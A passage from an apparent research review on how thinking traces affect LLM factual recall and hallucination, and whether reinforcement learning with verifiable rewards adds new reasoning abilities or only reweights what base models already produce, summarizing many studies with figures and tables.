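Calderon and colleagues tested encoding only with thinking off, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. They tested knowledge with thinking both on and off.

Of the 13 models, the strongest, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25–33% of them, and even with thinking they failed on 11–12%. Smaller models encoded fewer of the facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85%, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%.

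The definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once, but as known only if it never fails. A model that passed each of the four questions 90% of the time, independently, would count as knowing only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the facts. But GPT-5 without thinking also had trouble with each type of question separately, recalling 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse.

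Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for nearly all the models when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list.

Thinking helped most where immediate recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 for popular ones. In the models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall without thinking, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. If thinking worked mainly through lucky guesses or deduction, whether a fact was encoded should matter less, especially since each question needs only one fact. Calderon and colleagues also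 found that answers to the same question became more consistent with thinking on, which counts against the idea that thinking helps by producing more varied guesses.

### How thinking helps a model remember

It isn't obvious why thinking should help with a question like where Oasis first played, which has no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall* using three hybrid models, which can answer with thinking on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so its stored knowledge is the same too. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of difficult short factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which are built from simple templates.

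They drew 100 answers to each question in each mode and calculated pass@k, which other researchers use mostly to compare models before and after training on mathematics. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as *k* grew. On SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k at some values of *k*. If thinking only made the model quicker to give answers that it already gave occasionally, the gap should have closed, because 100 immediate attempts would have included most of those answers. To summarize the effect, Gekhman and colleagues averaged the relative gain over all values of *k*, with more weight on the larger ones:

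Ω = Σ *k* × (on*ₖ* − off*ₖ*) / off*ₖ* ÷ Σ *k*

onₖ and offₖ are pass@k with thinking on and off, and both sums run from k = 1 to 100. The measure was no higher for questions labelled as needing several steps than for simple ones, although only about a tenth of the SimpleQA-Verified questions had that label.

The next experiments, all on Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested how the trace improves accuracy. First, the researchers replaced each trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. Compared with thinking off, the filler raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 20.6% to 26.2%. On EntityQuestions, accuracy went up from 45.7% to 55.4%. The filler contains no arguments or facts, so this gain can't come from its content.

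Longer filler improves the model's answers even though the text itself is no use, probably because the network carries out more computation as it processes more tokens. To check that the gain didn't come only from thinking mode, in which the model may have had more training, the researchers kept that mode on but used the filler sentence only once. The model did consistently worse than with the full-length filler. For example, when asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, it wrongly answered 2019 with thinking off and with the single sentence, but correctly answered 2018 with the long filler. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

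Filler of any length scored lower on Ω than real thinking. To test whether the facts in the trace explained the remaining difference, the researchers had a model extract them into a short list. They removed anything that restated the question or revealed either the correct answer or the model's final answer. They then turned thinking off and included the list in the prompt. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k and did much better than meaningless text of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model correctly named Birendra when given a list of the first nine, but named the seventh king when given meaningless text. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to priming in human memory, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall.

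They credit most of the benefit of thinking to these recalled facts. That is fair for pass@k at large *k*, but filler seems to matter more for a single answer. In another of the paper's experiments, ordinary thinking scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. Measured against those scores, filler alone produced about three-quarters of the improvement on SimpleQA-Verified and a larger share on EntityQuestions.

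When a model recalls related facts in its reasoning, it may invent some of them. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each trace using a model with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. The difference shrank but didn't disappear. This is still a correlation, since nobody inserted false facts to test their effect. An invented fact may be a sign that the model's memory of the subject is poor, rather than the cause of the wrong answer.

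### Answers that thinking overturns

An average improvement can hide many individual losses. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five Qwen3 models the same trivia questions from the TriviaQA benchmark with thinking off and on. The percentages below are shares of all the questions.

| Qwen3 model | Thinking corrects a wrong answer | Thinking overturns a right answer | Net gain |
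|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.32% | 5.38% | 6.94 points |
| 4B | 12.15% | 5.83% | 6.32 points |
| 8B | 11.74% | 7.50% | 4.24 points |
| 14B | 10.45% | 6.75% | 3.70 points |
| 32B | 10.22% | 6.27% | 3.95 points |

The 8B model answered 52.18% of the questions correctly without thinking, so it lost about one in seven of its correct answers when thinking was turned on. The 32B model lost about one in ten, and the 1.7B model more than one in five. Some of the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right must be due to chance, because the models sample their answers and would sometimes answer the same question differently even in the same mode.

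The traces suggest that chance doesn't explain all of the overturned answers. One model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island when thinking was off, but with thinking on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Many of the traces for overturned answers contain doubts such as "Hmm, not sure". A model can settle such doubts in mathematics by redoing the calculation, but it has nothing to check a half-remembered fact against.

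These results count against the elaboration view. Thinking changed whether the 8B model's answer was correct on about 19% of the questions, which couldn't happen if thinking only added arguments to fixed answers.

### More thinking, more attempts

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions. They note that turning thinking on can help, but most of the models did not become consistently more accurate when they thought for longer. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy.

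Longer thinking often led to more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleQA-Verified comes, it raised the share of questions answered wrongly by 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The prompt told these models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say that they didn't know. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions that it had declined to answer when it thought for less time. xAI's Grok-3 mini made fewer errors when it thought for longer, but 93.1% of the errors it avoided on SimpleQA became refusals rather than correct answers. Much of the effect of longer thinking is therefore on whether the model attempts an answer.

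In one trace, gpt-oss-20b first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the date, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues see this as confirmation bias. They also report that the eventual wrong answer first appears 17.2% of the way through the trace at high effort, compared with 45.7% at low effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens, and the percentages are weak evidence that the model settles on an answer sooner.

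They also offer a theoretical reason for the limited gains. Some facts, like a stranger's birthday, are arbitrary and can't be worked out from the question. A thinking trace comes entirely from the question and the model's weights, so it can't contain more information about an arbitrary fact than the weights do. This limits what thinking can achieve, but WikiProfile suggests that immediate answers often fall well below that limit.

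The benefit of more effort varies widely between newer models. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that could fit either of two similar scientists, and a fact that ruled one out. The models had to choose between the two names without looking anything up. The error rates over 2,925 questions were as follows.

| Model | Less or no thinking | More thinking |
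|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.90% | 6.22% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.23% | 10.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.76% | 10.26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.50% | 3.15% |

The increase for Gemini is only 19 questions and could be due to chance. Gemini's low error rate may also be misleading, because a Gemini model helped write the questions.

Hu, Tong and colleagues also asked about the deciding facts separately. In 60.66% of Claude's errors at low effort, the model had answered both of these questions correctly. It could recall the relevant facts but didn't use them when choosing between the names. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model got more than 3.4% of the questions wrong. Access therefore requires a model to retrieve a fact when a different question depends on it, as well as when asked for it directly.

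The newest models answer many more factual questions correctly. The summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of SimpleQA-Verified correctly, up from about 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. But accuracy and caution don't always improve together. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis, but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know the answer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and so gives more correct and more incorrect answers, with about the same net score. These comparisons between models don't isolate the effect of thinking or of reasoning training, because the models differ in many other ways.

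### Bad evidence in the prompt

Models also make factual errors when they rely on poor evidence that someone gives them. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models notice statistics that can't be right. A model read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, for example of how many customers a company keeps, and then gave its own. In some versions, an analyst who disagreed with the others quoted an impossible statistic, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400 customers. A sample that size should give an interval about 4 points wide.

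They measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means the model matched the others' average, and a score of 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. If the others average 82%, the analyst says 49% and the model settles on 55%, the score is (82 − 55)/(82 − 49) = 27/33 ≈ 0.82.

When six models reviewed the customer claim alone, each identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the group conversation, impossible statistics gave the analyst nearly as much influence as valid ones. Thinking didn't help the four hybrid models. With thinking on or off, their average score with impossible statistics was within 0.03 of their score with valid ones. Some models noticed the problem in their traces but still endorsed the analyst. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the customer statistic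 in 29.4% of its traces and endorsed the analyst in about half of those.

These averages overstate the blind spot. They combine three subjects, and in one, marketing, the models rarely identified the flaw even when they reviewed the claim alone. On the customer question, where the flaw was easiest to see, the models gave the flawed claim somewhat less weight. Asked which source was most credible, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the analyst 98% of the time when the statistics were valid and 52% when they were impossible. Still, thinking didn't reliably lead models in these tests to use a check they could perform.

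Thinking also helps less when the prompt contains false information. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added short passages to 6,828 school science questions. Without a passage, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 9.87 points. With two misleading passages, the gain was only 2.16 points, from 74.87% to 77.03%. For the other model, Hunyuan-7B, thinking lowered accuracy by 1.11 points in the same condition. The paper concludes that thinking amplifies the harm from misinformation, but in almost every condition the models were still more accurate with thinking on. Misleading passages reduced their accuracy more with thinking on partly because they started from a higher score.

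### Factual accuracy before and after reasoning training

Almost all of the experiments so far did not vary the model's training. In 2025, two studies compared reasoning models with models without reasoning training and reached opposite conclusions. The question was topical because OpenAI had reported that its o3 model hallucinated (stated false things as fact) more than the earlier o1. Both models are now several generations old, and because both are reasoning models, comparing them reveals little about the effect of reasoning training.

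*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared six pairs of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and found that the reasoning models hallucinated more, doing worse on all three benchmarks. Four of the six reasoning models were made by distillation. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect depended on the training method. Some of its accuracy results before and after training are below.

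| Starting or comparison model | Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
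| MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

Models that were fine-tuned on reasoning examples and then trained with reinforcement learning improved, while most of the others got worse. GLM's improvement on SimpleQA is within sampling error, but its improvement on TriviaQA is not. Yao and colleagues also list Qwen3-32B as a success for the combined method, but they compared the finished model with thinking on and off, so that result reflects the effect of thinking rather than of training.

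Both studies compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 and got opposite results. Because the models were the same, the disagreement must come largely from the tests. SimpleQA and TriviaQA test whether a model can recall facts. Li and Ng's benchmarks include TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and HaluEval, in which the model chooses between two proposed answers. A model might become better at retrieving obscure facts and worse at resisting a plausible falsehood. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, and both R1 and V3 later went through preference training.

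The worst losses are hard to explain as lost knowledge. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answered about a third as many trivia questions correctly as the model it was trained from. Yao and colleagues found that models trained only by reinforcement learning tended to repeat the same flawed line of thought, and sometimes gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. They also measured how much each kind of training had changed the weights and concluded that forgetting was not a sufficient explanation. Reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't reward a model for answering trivia questions well, so it may damage the way the model answers without erasing the facts.

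Li and Ng offer a different explanation. They examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false reasoning steps, which training doesn't check when it rewards only the final answer. Their sample leaves out questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so it can't show whether R1 made more errors overall. When they trained models with an extra reward for reasoning steps that agreed with supplied evidence, the models hallucinated less and did better at mathematics.

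Wang, Zheng and colleagues also trained a model to overturn fewer correct answers when it thinks. For each trivia question, they grouped six answers with thinking and two without, and calculated the advantages across all eight. If the immediate answers are usually right, they raise the group's average reward, so a trace that leads to a wrong answer receives a larger penalty. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across six factual benchmarks rose from 27.59% to 29.57%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions, using only answers with thinking, reached 27.92%. All the training questions came from TriviaQA, so the gains on the other benchmarks probably reflect better use of stored facts rather than learning new ones.

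Training improved the handling of doubtful statistics much less. Pradhan and Goley tested the open model OLMo 3 after each training stage. The difference in influence between valid and impossible statistics was 0.02 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.06 after the final round of RLVR, an improvement barely larger than the sampling error. The first model already wrote thinking traces, so the comparison covers only the later part of reasoning training.

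The filler experiment provides an indirect clue about reasoning training. Gekhman and colleagues recount that early language models did not benefit when filler replaced their reasoning, though later work showed that models could be trained to use it. Gemini 2.5 Flash does benefit from filler, and as far as anyone outside Google knows, it was never trained on it. Reasoning training may have taught it to use the extra computation. But Gemini also differs from the early models in size and much else, so researchers would need to confirm this by repeating the experiment on the model as it was before reasoning training.

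### Whether better recall is a changed belief

WikiProfile's two definitions roughly match the two main accounts of belief. Encoding is evidence of a stored representation. Knowing requires consistent answers across wordings and directions, so it is closer to the dispositional account, though it covers only what the model says, not what it does. The strongest models can recall between 10% and 20% of the facts only by thinking.

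Suppose reasoning training lets a model recall such a fact for the first time. On the dispositional account, the model's beliefs have changed, while on the representational account, it already had the belief and can now retrieve it more easily. On both accounts, the new answer agrees with a fact the model had already stored, as the access view holds.

The overturned answers don't fit that description. The model that changed its answer on Christmas Island from Australia to the United Kingdom made up a false claim in its trace and relied on it, rather than retrieving a better-hidden fact. Nothing suggests that this claim lasts beyond the conversation, so it is hardly a standing belief. But if training makes a model more likely to reason its way from correct answers to wrong ones, it has given the model a tendency that the access view doesn't explain.

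The premise that training leaves stored knowledge unchanged is still plausible, but the before-and-after studies don't test it, because they measure only how well models answer questions. The encoding tasks from WikiProfile could test it directly. If MiMo-7B-RL-Zero completed the Wikipedia passages as well as its starting model does, its losses on TriviaQA would come from failing to recall facts it still stores. If it did much worse, training would have damaged the stored facts, and the premise would be false for that model.

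## Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

The case for the elaboration view also assumes that reasoning training adds no abilities because the starting model could already reach the same solutions, though less often. The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems, sampling up to 1,024 answers to each problem. For mathematics they started from raw pretrained models, so instruction tuning and distillation don't complicate the comparison.

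### One attempt against hundreds

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

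| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 150 steps added 1.2 points to accuracy on the new problems and took 2.7 points off pass@256.

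Accuracy can rise while coverage (the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts) falls, because training can make a model better at some problems and worse at others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) is 10%, and its coverage over 256 attempts (pass@256) is practically 100%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

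On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved all but one of those.

This pattern is unsurprising because RLVR trains a model only on answers the model produces. A solution with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in less than 1% of groups of eight sampled answers. If every answer in a group is wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

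### Lucky guesses

Pass@k can overstate the ability of a model that guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to grade the reasoning of Qwen2.5-32B before and after RLVR. On this measure, the trained model scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

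They also explain how RLVR can improve reasoning even when it checks only the final answer. Suppose 20% of a model's traces reason correctly, and that these reach the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 10% for flawed traces. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an average advantage of about +1.46 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning, so training makes correct reasoning more common. The argument holds only if the groups of answers are large and correct reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning. It also requires that the model already reasons correctly some of the time, so it doesn't show that RLVR can create correct reasoning in a model that has none.

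Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, an easy benchmark, the starting model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess will almost never pass all the tests. Lucky guesses probably inflate the starting models' scores in mathematics, but they can't easily explain the programming results.

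### Longer training and more samples

Another reply is that these models hadn't trained for long enough. Researchers at Nvidia developed ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, and reported that it expanded the range of problems a model could solve. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had made by distillation, on mathematics, code, science and puzzles. The second version trained for 3,000 steps, and the researchers periodically reset the reference copy, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero.

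In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom helped develop ProRL, checked the claim question by question. They drew at least 1,024 answers per question from each model, and up to 16,384 for some puzzles. Both models solved 2,388 of the 3,404 questions. The second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model didn't, and the starting model solved 175 that ProRL didn't. Some questions would change groups by chance if the researchers sampled again, but chance should affect both groups about equally, so it can't explain a ratio of more than three to one.

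Most of ProRL's improvement was on problems the starting model could already solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version of ProRL succeeded in 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model scored 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model scored 40%. On three other puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead however many attempts the researchers allowed.

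Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the losses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, report that ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps and started again when they increased the number of answers per problem from 16 to 512. In their analysis of a single update, raising the probability of sampled correct answers can make unsampled ones less likely, and a larger sample leaves fewer correct answers unsampled. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens among 128,000, small samples made some correct tokens less likely, but very large samples did not. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that coverage may shrink at first and widen later, once common solutions have become so likely that further updates reach the rare ones, but it demonstrates this only in a toy example.

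The choice of training problems matters too. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) chose problems according to the limits of what the model could solve. Average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models and 10.3 points higher than with ordinary RLVR. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that even standard training made some problems solvable that a model had failed 256 times. But the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so the gains did not show in the overall score.

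Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both effects in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after training it on mathematics for 200 steps. On most tests, accuracy rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the starting model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

Training can raise pass@1024 without teaching the model a new method. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. If training raises a solution's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, its pass@1024 goes from about 10% to almost 100%, even though the model could already produce that solution before training. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, shifting probability among existing strategies is enough to widen coverage on some benchmarks and narrow it on others.

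They also compared the strategies in 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the starting model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search. This suggests that training may add new strategies, but a strategy that the starting model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

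Distillation widens coverage more clearly than RLVR does. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had much higher coverage than its starting model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same problems, some by imitation and others by RLVR. Imitation maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while RLVR reduced it on four. The claim that reasoning training adds no abilities therefore applies to RLVR, and many reasoning models get much of their ability from imitation.

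### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model's score also depends on how many tokens it may write. An answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong, so a model can score higher just by finishing sooner. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separates this effect from the others. Yang compared 20 published models trained by RLVR with the models they started from, all of which already wrote thinking traces. The models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Each wrote eight answers per problem on two main tests, with 300 physics problems and 500 mathematics problems, under several token limits.

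If *f* is the share of answers a model finishes and *a* is the accuracy of the finished ones, its score is *f* × *a*. When reach is zero, the change in score splits into two parts:

finishing = (*f*_trained − *f*_start) × *a*_trained

reliability = *f*_start × (*a*_trained − *a*_start)

Suppose training raises the share of finished answers from 0.60 to 0.90 and the accuracy of finished answers from 0.70 to 0.75. The score rises from 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 to 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675, a gain of 0.255. Finishing more answers accounts for 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225 of the gain, and higher accuracy accounts for 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. This split includes the 0.015 that comes from both improving together in the share for finishing. Including it in the share for accuracy instead would make the split 0.21 and 0.045.

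Reach measures success on problems that the starting model can't solve. Let *U* be the problems on which the starting model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong, and let *U*′ be the same for the trained model. With *n* problems in total,

reach = (1/*n*) × (sum of the trained model's scores on *U* − sum of the starting model's scores on *U*′)

The subtraction is needed because a model can fail all eight attempts at a problem by bad luck, which would make the other model look as if it had solved something the first couldn't. When reach isn't zero, Yang calculates the other two parts on the problems outside *U* and adds the subtracted amount back to reliability, so that the three parts sum to the total change.

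At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in scores, counting losses as well as gains. In an extreme case, the second version of ProRL finished 99% of its physics answers at its training limit of 8,000 tokens, up from 45%. Its score rose by 17.8 points. Finishing more answers added 20.3 points, and a drop in reliability subtracted 2.6. The drop is partly an artefact, because the extra problems it finished were harder. On problems that both models finished, reliability rose by 2.3 points.

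Giving the starting models more tokens often helped them as much as training had. Yang selected problems on which training had helped models both finish and score higher at 4,000 tokens. On those problems, the trained models scored 0.68 at that limit and the starting models scored 0.44. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 0.80.

Sixteen of the 20 models had trained with limits generous enough for their starting models to finish at least 93% of their physics answers. In these 16, reliability rose by an average of 3.2 points, while the share of answers finished rose by only 0.2. To explain the improvement, Yang had Claude Opus 5.5 look for the decisive step in 40 problems that the starting model sometimes solved and the trained model solved more often. In 12 cases the difference was in the form of the answer or the grading, and in two the proposed step turned out not to be decisive.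 In the remaining 26, the step appeared somewhere in the starting model's own answers. In 17 of these, the starting model's wrong answers stated the step but didn't carry it through.

Reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets, which included a harder physics set and recent competition mathematics. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed a real difference between the models on just five (3.5%). Of the first 121, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. The difference disappeared on another 22 when Yang generated fresh answers, and on nine the answers differed only in form, which left three real differences. Yang read through the other 23 problems and found two more.

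### Whether the result generalizes

Eight failed attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time, and even one that succeeds 31% of the time has a 5% chance of doing so. Treating eight failures as inability makes the starting model look weaker than it is, so the list of apparent new abilities should be too long. Almost everything on that list disappeared after further checks, which makes the evidence for the few that remained more convincing.

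But eight attempts can also be too few to detect new abilities. If training gave a model a 5% chance of solving a problem it could never solve before, the model would still usually fail all eight attempts. Reach is also a net figure, so gains and losses can cancel out.

The definition leaves out another group of problems, those that the starting model never solved but on which it left at least one answer unfinished. These problems account for about a tenth of the gain in models with generous training limits and about a third in models with tight ones. When given 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the trained models had solved. Counting these problems as unsolved would raise ProRL's reach to 6.7 points.

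Eighteen of the 20 models are also small, with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Four of the five largest showed more reach on physics than any of the smaller ones, but the grading program was more likely to reject correct answers from large models because of their form. With a more lenient grader, the 32-billion-parameter model's reach fell from 1.3 points to 0.4. Every starting model already wrote thinking traces, so the study measures what further RLVR adds to a reasoning model. Yue and colleagues' experiments on raw models are better evidence about the first round of RLVR.

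Larger training runs could behave differently. Wen and colleagues note that the cost of RLVR keeps most studies to models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Cheng and colleagues' 2026 experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters and at most 200 training steps. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is far larger and was trained for much longer, but its improvement on AIME 2024 doesn't show whether its starting model could have solved the same problems in a thousand attempts. Outsiders can't make this comparison for the strongest closed models because they don't have the starting models. The evidence therefore supports a claim only about small and medium-sized models, mostly trained on mathematics, and the question remains open for the largest ones.

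Yang also tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter model new physics by giving it what it lacked while it trained with RLVR, for example through hints or a stronger model's solutions. None of the four methods that Yang could evaluate improved performance on new problems more than plain RLVR did. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on them from 10% to 28% but had no effect on 293 others. These runs lasted at most 60 updates, so they are weak evidence about training on ProRL's scale.

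### Changing the first words of an answer

If the starting model already contains the solutions, it should be possible to bring them out without training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* by writing the first two tokens of the answer and letting the model continue. Opening with a full stop and two line breaks, followed by "Okay", raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, while the version trained by RLVR scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, opening with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version.

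They found these openings without using correct answers. They listed 20 that the model was already fairly likely to write, then chose the one that gave the most agreement among its answers to the same problem. Length doesn't explain the improvement, because some other openings produced answers twice as long and lowered accuracy. RLVR made the same openings more common, raising the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

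The openings work because of the model's earlier training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the data from a late stage of Olmo's pretraining. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and repeated the stage. Opening with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% when the data was unchanged. So the ability that RLVR brings out can come from imitating reasoning traces during pretraining. However, none of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried worked on Llama 3.1 8B.

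### A few later decisions

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on harder problems, the 120 from AIME 2022 to 2025. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it that they had trained by RLVR, and they built a hybrid of the two. At each position, the hybrid compares the two models' most likely tokens. If they match, the base model generates the next token as usual, and if they differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's choice. They differed at about 4% of positions.

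| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Starting model, opening with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| The same, using its own likeliest token where the models differ | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| Hybrid, using the trained model's token where they differ | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

Beginning the answer with "Alright" recovered 35% of the improvement from training, and the hybrid recovered 90.5%. Every hybrid answer also began with "Alright", so the 5.2 points it gained beyond the opening came from the later choices.

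In the hybrid's correct answers to problems that the starting model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of these choices were ordinary differences of wording. Others started a check. For instance, the starting model would have moved on after adding up a total, but the trained model's "Wait" led to a search for double-counting. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules lowered accuracy, to 4.48% in one version, so the benefit depends on where the word appears.

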